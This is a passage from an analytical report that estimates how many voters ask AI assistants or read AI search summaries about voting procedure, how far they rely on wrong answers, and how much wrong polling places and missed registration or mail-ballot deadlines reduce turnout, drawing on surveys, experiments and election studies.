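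The potential audience is large. In Pew's February survey, 60 percent of adults said they read AI summaries at the top of search results, 30 percent said they do not, and 10 percent were unsure. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that by August, 77 percent said they came across the summaries at least sometimes. The share who said they see them often or extremely often rose from 45 percent in 2025 to 59 percent. Eddy notes that people may be noticing the summaries more as well as encountering more of them.

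These figures cover searches on every subject, and voting may be an exception. In February 2026, Google began returning only links for many election queries, while States United's spot checks suggested that other topics still received written summaries on the same days. Summaries of election topics reappeared on several days that month before links replaced them again, so whether a voter saw an AI-written deadline may have depended on the day they searched.

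No survey among these sources asked how many people read an AI summary about voting procedure, so this part of q needs a rough calculation. In the Change Research poll, about four times as many voters expected to use Google as a chatbot to learn about candidates. If the same ratio holds for procedure, about 13 percent of adults took a procedural question to Google in 2026. Suppose that a quarter of them were shown a written summary and that 60 percent of those people read it. Then:

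**13% × 25% × 60% ≈ 2%**

The weakest number here is the share of searchers who saw a summary, put at a quarter. If Google showed only links for nearly every voting query, the result would be close to zero, and if half of searchers saw a summary, it would be about 4 percent. Some of these people will also have asked a chatbot, so adding the result to Pew's 3 percent counts them twice.

Better data may come from the Shorenstein Center's *2026 Voting Information Trends* (2026), a Harvard project that combines surveys with records of people's online behaviour to track how they find information about registration, polling places and other mechanics of voting. Such records could show whether a search for a polling place produced an AI summary, something few searchers could accurately recall weeks later.

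### New voters and people who have moved

An average value of q hides the voters for whom it matters most. Someone who has voted at the same school for twenty years will seldom ask for its address and can ignore a wrong answer. First-time voters have to register, learn which documents they need and find a polling place. People who have moved, like Ruth in the earlier example, may have an outdated registration and a different polling place.

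Young adults, who include most first-time voters, are the heaviest users of assistants. Sixty-six percent of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23 percent of those 65 and older. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026), 72 percent of adults under 30 said they read the summaries. In Pew's October survey, 11 percent of adults under 50 were using chatbots for election information, compared with 4 percent of older adults. If procedural questions made up the same share in both age groups, q for chatbots would be about 4.4 percent among the younger adults and 1.6 percent among the older ones. The real gap is probably wider, because older voters have had more elections to learn the rules.

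Suppose that new voters and recent movers are one-fifth of eligible voters and ask two-thirds of the procedural questions that chatbots receive. Both shares are invented for illustration. With an overall rate of 3.2 percent, about 11 percent of that group would ask, compared with just over 1 percent of everyone else. An estimate that applied the overall rate to everyone would assign most of the wrong answers to settled voters, who have the least to lose from them.

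People with lower incomes tend to move more often, but 41 percent of lower-income adults use chatbots, compared with 66 percent of upper-income adults. The effects of youth and income on chatbot use may therefore partly cancel out among movers, though no published breakdown shows by how much.

Language also matters because assistants make more errors in Spanish. Hispanic adults use chatbots at the national rate of 49 percent, so there is no reason to assume they are less exposed. In the Change Research poll, 21 percent of voters of colour expected to consult a chatbot about candidates, compared with 12 percent of white voters. Asian adults had the highest rate of chatbot use in Pew's survey, 70 percent, but that figure represents only English speakers. It leaves out citizens who would rather ask in Chinese or Vietnamese, and the audits of voting answers covered only English and Spanish.

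Exposure will probably keep growing. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* cites earlier figures showing that 4 percent of voters looked for political information online in 1996, 18 percent in 2000 and 29 percent in 2004. If the use of assistants grows similarly, a value of q measured in 2026 will be too low for 2028, when a presidential election will also bring in more people who do not usually vote.

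### What people say about trust

Surveys of trust suggest that few people would rely on an assistant without checking. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults in July and August, only 9 percent had high confidence in the accuracy of what they read from AI tools and search results, and 49 percent had little or none. Taken at face value, these answers would put r at around 10 percent.

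One reason not to take them that way is that the people who distrust chatbots most tend not to use them. In Pew's February survey, 45 percent of adults who do not use chatbots gave doubts about accuracy as a major reason, and another 30 percent gave them as a minor one. Among users, 58 percent said that chatbots make them better informed, and 10 percent said less informed. Since r describes only people who have asked and received an answer, a trust rating averaged over all adults gives too low a value for r.

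This selection is weaker for AI search summaries, because people who avoid chatbots still see the summaries. But those people may not realize that AI wrote them. The tenth of adults who are unsure whether they read AI summaries cannot consistently apply their doubts about AI when they search.

Checking also takes effort, and people who distrust an answer do not always check it. Only 20 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 57 percent of people who get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes, yet they still use chatbots for news.

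The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) also describes voters who used assistants despite doubts about them. A Baltimore man asked Claude to summarize the candidates in Maryland's primary, checked some of the links and then filled in his ballot. This took an hour, compared with about 20 hours for his previous research. A Georgia voter who had asked ChatGPT for the most libertarian candidate said, "I am not sure that everything was correct." These voters were choosing candidates rather than looking up a deadline, but partial checking complicates any estimate of r, because a person who checks two links out of six will catch an error only if it is in one of those two.

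Trust can also be much higher for a tool built for voters. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas around the 2024 election. Those who used the chatbot rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased, and reported a stronger intention to vote. An assistant that displays official voting data may inspire similar confidence, which is justified if the data are right. But a voter with that confidence has less reason to check whether the assistant has applied the data correctly to their circumstances.

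### What people do on search pages

People's browsing behaviour differs greatly from what they say in surveys about trust. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, analysed the March 2025 searches of 900 US adults who agreed to share their browsing data. Users clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1 percent of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26 percent of pages with a summary and 16 percent of pages without.

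Assuming that everyone who did not click accepted the summary would put r for AI search above 90 percent, which is too high for voting questions. Many searches are about trivial matters, such as an actor's age, that people have little reason to check. Someone who does not click may also check by searching again or asking a relative. The comparison between pages with and without summaries does not prove that summaries reduce clicking, because Google tends to show summaries for questions that a short answer can settle.

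A citation alone does not protect most readers, because a source that only one visitor in a hundred opens will correct few errors, however accurate it is. Some citations also fail to support the text beside them. States United cites a study, commissioned by The New York Times, that tested Google's AI summaries on general questions. Depending on the model, between 37 and 56 percent of the answers made claims that their sources did not back up. A voter who opens the link may notice the mismatch, but one who only sees that there is a link may trust the answer more than they should.

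### Experiments with wrong answers

Experiments can measure reliance more directly than browsing records, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked participants to research and compare products, randomly giving them either a traditional search engine or a search tool built on a language model. Participants with the language model finished faster and typed fewer, more complex queries. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the model's information was right, but when it was wrong they relied on it too much and made less accurate decisions.

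In a second experiment, the researchers used colour to highlight the parts of answers that were more likely to be wrong. Participants who saw the highlighting caught many more of the errors, and the highlighting had little effect on most other measures, such as how they used the tool. People were therefore able to check answers when they were shown where to look. Voters get no such signal from an assistant that states an expired deadline in the same tone as a correct one.

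Si, Goyal and colleagues found a similar pattern with factual claims in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). Their 80 participants judged whether claims were true, using either a model's explanations or passages from a search engine. Those given explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they too readily accepted explanations that were wrong. They did this less when the model argued both for and against each claim, but they were still not significantly more accurate than participants with search results.

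The wording of an assistant's answer has some effect on whether people follow it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers opened with a first-person expression of doubt, such as the one in the title, participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. They seem to have improved because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. A general notice that AI can make mistakes is even more impersonal, so it probably has little effect.

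Links also helped in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 308 people on factual questions. Adding an explanation made participants more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response came with sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Links probably help less in everyday use, since Google users open a summary's links in only 1 percent of visits. The likely reason for the difference is that participants in an experiment know they are being tested on accuracy and have set aside time for the task, while people searching at home often want only a quick answer.

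The British researchers' trials also suggest that people generally believe what a model tells them. Participants who discussed political topics with an AI model came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, gaining about as much knowledge as those who searched the internet themselves. Believing the model helps when it is right, but a voter who has never learned the correct deadline has nothing to compare a wrong one with.

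### How far the experiments apply to voting

Real voters have some reasons to be more careful than participants in these studies. Most people care more about losing a vote than about getting a question wrong in an online experiment. They can also settle most procedural questions on a single official site, whereas comparing products or judging a medical claim may require several sources. In States United's early 2026 tests, about four in ten of ChatGPT's answers referred users to such a site.

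But an error about voting can be unusually hard to notice, because a wrong date looks as plausible as a right one. The question may also seem too simple to need checking. As assistants improve, users will see fewer mistakes and have less reason to be careful, so r may rise as the misleading-answer rate falls. If it does, halving the number of misleading answers would reduce the harm by less than half.

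Reliance should also vary with the kind of error. A committed voter has a reason to check an answer that registration has closed, but not an answer that two weeks remain. That suggests a higher r for falsely reassuring errors than for discouraging ones, at least among committed voters. People who were only half inclined to vote may accept a discouraging answer without checking it. Voters given the wrong polling place usually have to look up the route, but a map will direct them there without revealing the error. None of the experiments tested these differences.

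### Ranges for exposure and reliance

A reasonable central estimate of q for the 2026 midterms is 5 percent of eligible voters, with a range of 2 to 10 percent. About 3 points come from Pew's survey of chatbot use, which is direct evidence but covers all adults, not just eligible voters. The other 2 points account for people who read AI search summaries or asked after mid-October, minus some overlap. The low end uses the bottom of Pew's margin of error and assumes that almost nobody read an AI summary about voting. The high end uses the top of the margin, raises it by half for late questions, and adds 4 points for summaries. For new voters and recent movers, around 10 percent is more realistic, but that figure depends on an assumption about how concentrated the questions are in those groups.

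For r, a central estimate of 60 percent and a range of 30 to 90 percent fit the evidence, all of which is indirect. Suppose that four in ten misleading answers point to an official site and half of the voters who see the pointer follow it, while a quarter of the others check on their own initiative. Then:

**r = 1 − (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25) = 0.65**

The newer links in ChatGPT justify a slightly lower figure. If every answer carried a prominent official link and two-thirds of voters used it, r would be about 33 percent. If voters checked as rarely as Google users click on anything in or below an AI summary, r would be about 90 percent. The experiments show that people follow wrong answers too often and that clear warnings and sources reduce the problem, but their tasks are too different from voting to be used to estimate r.

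## What moving or misplacing the polling place does to turnout

A voter who goes to the wrong address can still vote if they find the right polling place before it closes. The vote-loss rate, d, depends on how many fail to do so. Nobody has measured this for assistants' errors, but election offices often move or close polling places. Political scientists have compared turnout among the affected voters with that of similar people whose polling place stayed the same.

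Changing a polling place can make voting harder in two ways. Voters have to learn where the new place is and how to get there, which takes less effort as they keep voting at the same place. They also have to travel there, which usually takes more time and effort the farther away it is. An assistant's error leaves the voter with a wasted trip and the effort of finding the right place, but it doesn't move that place farther away. The most useful estimates here are therefore those that separate the effect of finding the polling place from the effect of travelling to it.

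### Los Angeles County in 2003

In 2003, California held a special election on whether to recall its governor. Every voter faced the same choices, so counties did not need different ballots for different neighbourhoods and could open fewer polling places. Los Angeles County cut its polling places from about 5,000 to 2,000, according to Binghamton Research's *Ballots in the balance* (2008), a university magazine article. About 3.6 million registered voters had to vote somewhere other than usual.

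Brady and McNulty (2011), in *Turning Out to Vote*, treated the county's cut in polling places as a natural experiment. They matched voters whose polling place had changed with similar voters whose polling place had not, and compared turnout. The comparison is fair only if both groups would otherwise have voted at the same rate. Brady and McNulty found no evidence that the county had moved more polling places for one party's voters than for the other's, which removes one possible source of bias but not all of them.

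Voting at polling places was 3.03 percentage points lower among people with a new polling place. Absentee voting, which in practice meant voting by mail, was 1.18 points higher, so overall turnout was 1.85 points lower. If the extra mail voters would otherwise have gone to the polls, about 39 percent of those deterred switched to mail and 61 percent did not vote. Across 3.6 million people, a loss of 1.85 points would be about 67,000 votes.

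*Blocks as Geographic Discontinuities* (Tomkins, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reports that in-person voting fell by 2 points among people whose new polling place was as far from home as the old one. These people had to find a new building but did not have to travel farther, so finding the new place accounts for about two-thirds of the overall 3.03-point fall, and extra travel for the rest. About 60 percent of the people deterred by having to find the new place did not vote at all, so this alone reduced overall turnout by about 1.2 points.

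The loss was larger for people whose new polling place was farther away, though later papers differ on the units. Cantoni (2020), in *A Precinct Too Far*, reports that an extra mile reduced in-person voting by up to 4 percentage points. Bagwe, Margitic and Stashko (2026), in *Polling Place Location and the Costs of Voting*, report the same result as a 4 percent fall in the likelihood of voting, with 1.8 percent due to finding the place and 2.2 percent due to distance. At the study's turnout of 55.1 percent, a 1.8 percent fall is only 1 percentage point. If the figures are percentage points instead, having to find the place reduced turnout by 1.8 points, which fits the 2 points that Tomkins and colleagues give. Either way, having to find the place reduced voting nearly as much as an extra mile of travel.

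### Other places that moved

The largest estimate comes from a 2006 school budget vote in Vestal, New York, held after the district had merged polling places. *Driving Saints to Sin* (McNulty, Dowling and Ariotti, 2009) also used matching and found that turnout fell by about seven points. Local budget votes get little news coverage, which may have left more people unaware of the change. That could explain the large drop even though people who vote on school budgets tend to be committed and might tolerate some inconvenience.

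In North Carolina, by contrast, moving polling places had almost no effect on total turnout. Clinton, Eubank and colleagues followed voters there through the presidential elections from 2008 to 2016 (*Polling place changes and political participation*, 2020). Fewer people voted in person on Election Day after a change, but most of those deterred voted early in person instead.

Tomkins and colleagues compared people on the same residential block. A precinct boundary sometimes runs down the middle of a street, so one side gets a new polling place while the other keeps the old one. Among 47,321 registered voters in six states, those given a new polling place between 2012 and 2016 were 1.3 percentage points less likely to vote in person on Election Day and 0.76 points more likely to vote early or by mail. The net drop in turnout was about half a point, which the researchers could not distinguish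 from zero.

Bagwe and colleagues tracked Pennsylvania voters from 2016 to 2018. They estimated that a new polling location, apart from any change in distance, reduced the likelihood of voting by 1 percentage point. That is close to the 1.2 points for Los Angeles, although the methods and decades differ.

### Distance without a move

Other studies exclude the effort of finding a new polling place by comparing neighbours whose polling places have not changed but are at different distances. Cantoni compared properties within 0.05 miles of a precinct border in nine cities and towns in Massachusetts and Minnesota, including Boston and Minneapolis. Households on either side of the border were alike except for where they voted. An extra 0.245 miles reduced turnout by 1 to 3 percentage points across four elections, or 4 to 12 points per mile.

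Bagwe and colleagues used a similar design for Pennsylvania and Georgia in 2018, with data on more than 15 million voters. Each extra mile reduced in-person voting by 2.8 percentage points in Pennsylvania and 1.4 in Georgia. In Pennsylvania, where voters needed an excuse to vote by mail, few people switched to mail, and total turnout fell by 2.6 points. In Georgia, where anyone could request a mail ballot, mail voting rose by 1.1 points and total turnout fell by only 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

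In the Pennsylvania data, neighbours on opposite sides of a border differed by an average of 0.38 miles in their distance from the polls. The gap in in-person voting between them was therefore about 1 point, compared with 2.8 points for a difference of a full mile.

The table gives the main results in percentage points. A dash means that the sources give no separate figure.

| What differed | Where and when | In-person voting | All voting |
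|---|---|---|---|
| New polling place | Los Angeles County, 2003 | −3.03 | −1.85 |
| New polling place | Vestal, New York, 2006 | – | about −7 |
| New polling place | North Carolina, 2008–2016 | a fall of less than 2 | about 0 |
| New polling place | Six states, 2016 | −1.3 | about −0.5 |
| New polling place, apart from distance | Pennsylvania, 2016–2018 | – | −1 |
| 0.245 miles farther | Nine municipalities in Massachusetts and Minnesota, 2012–2016 | – | −1 to −3 |
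| Farther than neighbours, usually by under a mile | Ten states, 2016 | −1.5 | about 0 |
| One mile farther | Pennsylvania, 2018 | −2.8 | −2.6 |
| One mile farther | Georgia, 2018 | −1.4 | −0.3 |

### Why the estimates differ

Access to other ways of voting explains part of the spread. It fits the contrast between Pennsylvania and Georgia, and in their same-block comparisons, Tomkins and colleagues found the least switching in states where few people voted early or by mail. But Pennsylvania and Georgia differ in many ways besides their mail ballot rules, and evidence from Minnesota goes against this explanation. Cantoni found that distance deterred voters there just as much after the state stopped requiring an excuse for absentee voting in 2014. Voters may need several elections to get into the habit of voting by mail, and Georgia had allowed it without an excuse since 2005.

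Whether voters walk to the polls also matters. In Pennsylvania, the quarter of voters who lived closest to their polling place, at an average of 0.4 miles, were 7.7 percentage points less likely to vote in person for each extra mile. For the quarter who lived farthest away, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. An extra half-mile takes about ten minutes on foot but only one or two by car. When Bagwe and colleagues measured distance in minutes, assuming that people within a mile walk, most of the difference between near and far voters disappeared. Walking also helps to explain Cantoni's large estimates, which come from dense cities. When Bagwe and colleagues selected neighbourhoods in their own two states that resembled Boston and Minneapolis, they found effects similar in size to Cantoni's.

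The reason for a move also affects how much it lowers turnout. Merging polling places, as in Los Angeles and Vestal, sends many voters farther and can lengthen the queues. In the six-state comparison, more of the reassigned voters lived in counties that had added polling places than in counties that had cut them, so some had a shorter trip. In-person voting fell by about 2 points among those whose new polling place was farther away, and by 0.5 points, with a margin of error of 1.5, among those whose new place was closer.

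Finally, people seem to tolerate more inconvenience in some elections than in others. In the municipalities that Cantoni studied, distance affected turnout three times as much in areas with many minority residents as in areas with few, but only outside presidential years. The results for North Carolina and the six states come entirely from presidential elections, so they may be too low for a midterm or a local vote.

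### From a moved polling place to a wrong address

None of these researchers studied people who were given a false address, as some Canadian voters were by telephone in 2011. Their estimates need adjusting to apply to voters misled by an AI assistant, and most of the adjustments are upward.

The biggest difference is that voters in these studies usually had official notice. Tomkins and colleagues say that election offices often write, by law or custom, to people whose polling place is changing, and the appendix to the North Carolina study (2019) includes one such mailer. Pennsylvania must announce polling places at least 20 days before an election, and Georgia at least 60. A notice spares voters most of the effort of finding the new location, and Tomkins and colleagues suspect that it also prompts some people to look into voting early or by mail. Someone who trusts an assistant's wrong address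 has no reason to look for the right one.

Some voters in the studies will have missed the notice and gone to their old polling place. They are the best parallel to a misled voter, but the published averages combine them with everyone who knew about the change. To take an invented figure, if one in ten reassigned voters went to the wrong place and they accounted for the entire 1.3-point fall in in-person voting in the six-state comparison, in-person voting within that group would have fallen by 13 points. A small average effect is therefore compatible with a large effect on the people who had the wrong address.

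Misled voters also generally cannot switch to voting by mail, because they discover the mistake at the wrong building on Election Day. In Los Angeles and Georgia, people could respond to a less convenient polling place by requesting a mail ballot weeks ahead. The fall in in-person voting is therefore a better guide to the effect of misinformation than the net fall in turnout. Using it raises the Los Angeles figure from 1.85 to 3.03 points and the Georgia figure from 0.3 to 1.4.

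Some voters sent to the wrong polling place will not have time for a second trip. In 2018, polls closed at 8 p.m. in Pennsylvania and 7 p.m. in Georgia. Someone who gets to the wrong school after work, twenty minutes before closing, may not reach the right one in time. Voters with an accurate notice rarely face this problem, so the studies barely capture it.

People who ask assistants for a polling place probably have fewer alternatives if the answer is wrong than the average registered voter. Many will be new voters or recent movers, while everyone in the six-state comparison had been registered at the same address for at least four years. Young voters may also be more easily deterred by distance. In Pennsylvania, the estimated loss per mile was 6.7 points for voters under 30 and between 1.8 and 2.6 points for older groups, although the differences were not statistically significant. In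 Georgia, Hispanic voters were less likely than white or Black voters to switch to mail when their polling place was farther away. That is a concern because assistants sometimes confuse voting locations with county election offices when answering in Spanish.

A wrong address can also stop someone from setting out. A person who believes the polling place is a mile farther away than it is faces the same decision as a person who actually has to travel the extra mile, so the distance studies apply directly. The effect should be modest for most drivers and larger for people who would have walked. Multiplying 2.8 points by the ten miles to a distant county office would overstate the effect, because the effect per mile shrinks as distances grow.

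Other differences lower the estimate. Voters in Los Angeles and Vestal often had a longer trip even if they knew where to vote, whereas a misled voter's real polling place is no farther away than before and its queue is no longer than usual. If the wrong address is a working polling place, a poll worker may redirect the voter or offer a provisional ballot. In a state that votes almost entirely by mail, such as Oregon, few people need a polling place.

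People who have looked up an address and travelled there want to vote more than the average person on the voter list, and are more likely to make a second trip if the address is wrong. But the list includes many people who would not have voted anyway and so had no vote to lose. A group of likely voters can therefore lose more votes per hundred people than the list as a whole, even if each of them is harder to deter.

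### A range for misdirecting errors

A reasonable central estimate is that a wrong polling-place address lowers turnout by 8 percentage points, with a range of 2 to 20, among people who still believe it when they would set out to vote. This loss includes people who give up after a poll worker redirects them. For these errors, the uncorrected share, u, should therefore exclude only voters who are corrected before the trip, so that no correction is counted twice.

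The central estimate assumes that three-quarters of the people who follow a wrong address would otherwise have voted in person. It also assumes that 5 percent of those voters discover the mistake too late to reach the right place. Pennsylvania's polls are open for 13 hours, so if voters arrived at an even rate, about 8 percent would come in the last hour, and some of them would still make it. For the remaining 95 percent, the fall in in-person voting in Los Angeles is the best available guide. A loss of 3.03 points at a turnout of 55.1 percent means that about 5.5 percent of voters gave up going to the polls. Then:

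**0.75 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.055) ≈ 0.08**

At the low end, nobody arrives too late to vote, and the only loss comes from the effort of finding the right place. That effort lowered turnout by 1 point in Pennsylvania and 2 points in Los Angeles, or about 1.7 and 3.6 percent of those who would have voted. Multiplying the midpoint of those percentages by three-quarters gives 2 points.

The high end describes a city where people walk to the polls and many vote after work. It assumes that 15 percent arrive too late and that 13 percent of the rest give up. The 13 percent comes from the Pennsylvania voters who lived closest to the polls. Their turnout fell by 7.7 points per mile, which is about 13 percent of the state's in-person turnout. The result is just under 20 points. Even the low end may be too high where voters can use any polling place in the county.

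The range does not cover answers that give the wrong day, which are also misdirecting errors. If the date is too early, the voter has to make an extra trip. A date after the election prevents every vote that the misled people would have cast, because voting is over by the time they arrive. If three-quarters of them would have voted, their turnout falls by 75 percentage points. Muse Spark's date for the Arizona primary was an error of this kind. Estimates should therefore treat wrong places and late dates separately, since one late date can do as much harm as nine or ten wrong addresses.

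## What missed deadlines do to registration and voting

A voter who goes to the wrong polling place can often still vote with extra effort, but one who misses the registration deadline cannot, unless the state offers another way to register. Even a provisional ballot will not count if the voter was not registered. Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, said that in some states people who have not registered by mid-October are "out", while Minnesotans can register at the polling place on Election Day (MinnPost, 2016).

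The harm also depends on when the voter asks. A wrong date does no further damage if the voter hears it after the true deadline. Where people can register at the polls, wrongly telling voters that registration has closed does the most harm in the last days of the campaign. Estimating the vote-loss rate, d, therefore requires some idea of how many people try to register late and how many of them would go on to vote.

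### Searches for registration after the deadline

The most direct evidence on late interest in registering comes from Google searches. In *Estimating Voter Registration Deadline Effects with Web Search Data*, Street, Murray and colleagues (2015) counted searches in each state for "register to vote", "voter registration" or either phrase with the state's name on each of the 67 days up to the 2012 presidential election. They also obtained voter files from 16 states, which gave the registration dates of 80 million people.

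While registration was open, days with many searches also had many registrations. The rank correlation between the two was 0.85, where 1 would mean that ranking the days by searches or by registrations gave the same order. The researchers fitted a model that predicted a day's registrations from its searches, adjusting for weekends and the rush on deadline day. They then applied the model to searches made after the deadline in states without Election Day registration. Their preferred version predicts that 3.5 million more people would have registered if every state had kept registration open through Election Day. Other versions gave between 3 and 4.5 million.

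Searches about registration peaked twice in most states, at the deadline and on the last two days of the campaign. Those two days accounted for 26 percent of all searches after the deadline. States with Election Day registration had a single peak, on and just before Election Day. If people ask AI assistants about registration at the same times, many voters in those states ask when being wrongly told that registration has closed does the most damage.

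Street and colleagues estimate that at least 80 percent of the extra registrants would have voted. They describe the gain in turnout as 3 percentage points, but their numbers fit a 3 percent increase in the number of voters better, and Street writes "3 percent" in a summary for a London School of Economics blog. They equate 5 million extra people with 4 percent of the electorate, which implies about 125 million voters. If 80 to 100 percent of the 3.5 million extra registrants had voted, they would have increased that total by 2.2 to 2.8 percent. With turnout near 60 percent of eligible voters, that is a gain of about 1.5 percentage points.

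### Testing the projection

The projection assumes that people who searched after the deadline were as likely to be ready to register as people who made the same search before it. Nobody can test this directly, because after the deadline people in those states could no longer register in time to vote. Late searchers might instead have been following the news or looking for their polling place.

The links people clicked suggest that most were looking for how to register, even on Election Day. The official page on how to register was the most-clicked result on over 90 percent of days. But after the deadline, the share of people who clicked through to official pages fell significantly in 19 states, rose in 12 and showed no significant change in 15. A fall does not prove that interest weakened, since some people will have seen in the search results that the deadline had passed and had no reason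 to click.

The researchers also left out each of the 16 states in turn and predicted its registrations from the others. In 14 states, the true number fell within the model's margin of error. In Delaware and New York, the model predicted too many registrations.

Iowa offers a better test because it introduced Election Day registration between the 2004 and 2008 elections. The researchers used only the 2004 relationship between searches and registrations to predict later registrations. They predicted 148,000 for September to November 2008, when the actual number was 103,000, and 100,000 for 2012, when it was 128,000. If the national projection were off by similar proportions, the true number would be between 2.4 and 4.5 million, a wider range than the model's own margin of error. The lower figure may be closer to what happens in the first election after a state changes its rules.

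If searches after the deadline were about half as strong a sign of interest as searches before it, the projection would still be around 2 million. It would fall to 1 million only if the signal were about 70 percent weaker.

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Using Google Searches to Predict Voter Registration* discards the count for Washington, D.C., because Google assigns a search to the place where someone makes it, and commuters inflated the count too much. The article also raises the possibility that the overall estimates might be too high. Commuting should affect the national total less, because a search by a New Jersey resident at work in New York still counts only once.

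### The dispute over same-day registration

Other researchers have compared turnout in states with and without same-day registration, but states that adopt it often had more engaged voters already. Street and colleagues list 15 earlier studies, with estimates ranging from a fall in turnout of 2 percentage points to a rise of 14. The average estimate was a rise of 6.4 points in studies published through the 1990s and 3 points in those published since 2000.

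Keele and Minozzi (2012), in *How Much is Minnesota Like Wisconsin?*, argue that the estimated effect of Election Day registration on turnout shrinks as the comparison improves. Minnesota introduced the reform in 1974 and Wisconsin in 1976. When Keele and Minozzi compared residents of those two states with similar people elsewhere in 1980, the reform appeared to raise turnout by 10.1 percentage points. The estimate fell to 4.1 points when they compared the change in the two states since 1972 with the change elsewhere. Minnesota's turnout had exceeded Wisconsin's by at least six points in every election from 1966 to 1972, before either state had the reform, so a simple comparison of the two in 1974 would include a gap that the law didn't cause.

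Keele and Minozzi's last comparison is between Wisconsin towns. Before the reform, only towns with at least 5,000 people had to register voters. Towns just above and just below that size should otherwise be alike. In 1974, turnout was about 1.5 percentage points lower in the towns that required registration. Letting people register at the polls cannot raise turnout more than abolishing registration would, so they treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of Election Day registration.

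That ceiling is uncertain because the margin of error runs from a loss of 5.8 points to a gain of 2.6, which does not rule out a sizeable effect. The comparison also describes towns of around 5,000 people in the 1970s, which probably had fewer students and recent movers than a large city does today. Still, a true effect of 1 to 2 points would fit both this result and the projection from Google searches, once that projection is converted to the same units.

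Later work suggests that the effect is larger than average among young people. In *Closing the Age Gap in Voter Turnout*, Hill (2021) reports research with Jake Grumbach on 1.6 million survey responses from 1978 to 2018. They compared turnout changes in states that adopted same-day registration with those in states that did not. Turnout rose by 3.2 to 7.3 points among people aged 18 to 24, depending on the statistical model, and usually by less among older groups. When they instead matched similar people across states, the gains differed less by age, at 6.3 points for the youngest group and 4.3 to 6 points for the others.

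| Comparison | Estimated effect on turnout, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average of studies published through the 1990s | +6.4 |
| Average of studies since 2000 | +3 |
| Minnesota and Wisconsin against other states, 1980 | +10.1 |
| Change in Minnesota and Wisconsin against change elsewhere, 1972–1980 | +4.1 |
| Wisconsin towns near 5,000 people, 1974 | at most about +1.5 |
| Ages 18 to 24, changes within states, 1978–2018 | +3.2 to +7.3 |
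| Ages 35 and over, changes within states, 1978–2018 | −1 to +4.5 |

None of these figures is a value for d, because they average over everyone, including the large majority who are already registered. *How Election Rules Affect Who Wins* (Grimmer and Hersh, 2024) argues that election rules have small effects overall partly because they tend to affect only a small share of the electorate. The effect on a person within that share can be much larger.

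In states with same-day registration, one in eight voters used it in 2012, according to a Pew Charitable Trusts finding reported by MinnPost. In a state with 65 percent turnout, those voters would be about 8 percent of everyone eligible. If same-day registration raises turnout by 3 percentage points, roughly three of every eight people who use it would not have voted without it, and the other five would have registered earlier. A voter who is wrongly told in late October that registration has closed can no longer register earlier, so the share of such voters who don't vote should be well above three in eight.

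### From a registration to a vote

Some people who miss a registration deadline would not have voted anyway. Street and colleagues' turnout figure of 80 percent or more is for late registrants in a presidential election, and people who register at the polls are already there to vote. In a midterm, some people who register in early October will lose interest by November, so 70 percent is a more cautious assumption.

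People who register long before they have an election in mind are a poor comparison for people who ask an assistant for a deadline a few days before it falls. Hill cites research in which letting 16- and 17-year-olds register in advance raised young people's chance of voting by at most 5 percentage points, but someone who asks about an imminent deadline has already shown more interest in voting than a teenager who fills in a form at school.

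Recent movers are a more relevant group. According to CIRCLE, a research centre on young people's civic participation, 26 percent of people aged 18 to 29 had moved in the past year, compared with 13 percent of the whole population. Many of them voted at their old address and intend to vote again. Yet only about a third of the young adults in Hill's national survey knew that they had to update their registration after moving. An assistant that gives the right deadline but leaves out this step can still prevent someone from voting.

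### Mail ballots and changing deadlines

Voters can easily confuse the last day to post a mail ballot with the last day it can arrive. Thirty-six states require mail ballots to arrive by Election Day, and five of those set an even earlier deadline, according to Movement Advancement Project's *Mail Ballot Receipt Deadlines*. Those 36 states hold 56 percent of eligible voters. The other 14 accept ballots that arrive after Election Day.

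States change these dates often. According to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Mail Ballot Deadlines, 2014-2024* (2026), 20 of 56 states and territories changed their date at least once in that decade, and those 20 did so twice on average. Kansas, North Dakota and Ohio then began requiring mail ballots to arrive by Election Day for 2026. Ohio had counted ballots that arrived up to ten days after the election in 2022 and up to four days after in 2024. An assistant that relies on a page from either of those elections will give Ohio voters a deadline that is too late.

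Even sources that look current can be wrong. The commission's list of states with changes gives only the 2026 change for Ohio and omits the earlier cut from ten days to four, which appears in its state-by-state table. What's on My Ballot's guide *Mail-In Voting 2026* says that Colorado accepts ballots for seven days after the election and North Carolina for three, but the commission's table shows that both states require them by Election Day. Colorado has had that deadline since at least 2014, and it mails every voter a ballot, so many people there could act on the mistake. A web search may lead an assistant to such a page.

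Court rulings can also leave an answer out of date. According to The Journalist's Resource, Mississippi began accepting ballots up to five business days after the election as an emergency measure in 2020 and later made the rule permanent. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that the rule conflicted with federal law. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision 5–4 in *Watson v. Republican National Committee* on June 29, 2026. An assistant that still relies on the appeals court's ruling will tell Mississippi voters that ballots must arrive by Election Day. Most people who believe this will mail their ballots earlier. The error becomes harmful when someone with a completed ballot asks on Election Day and decides that mailing it is pointless. The Ohio error is more dangerous because it encourages delay.

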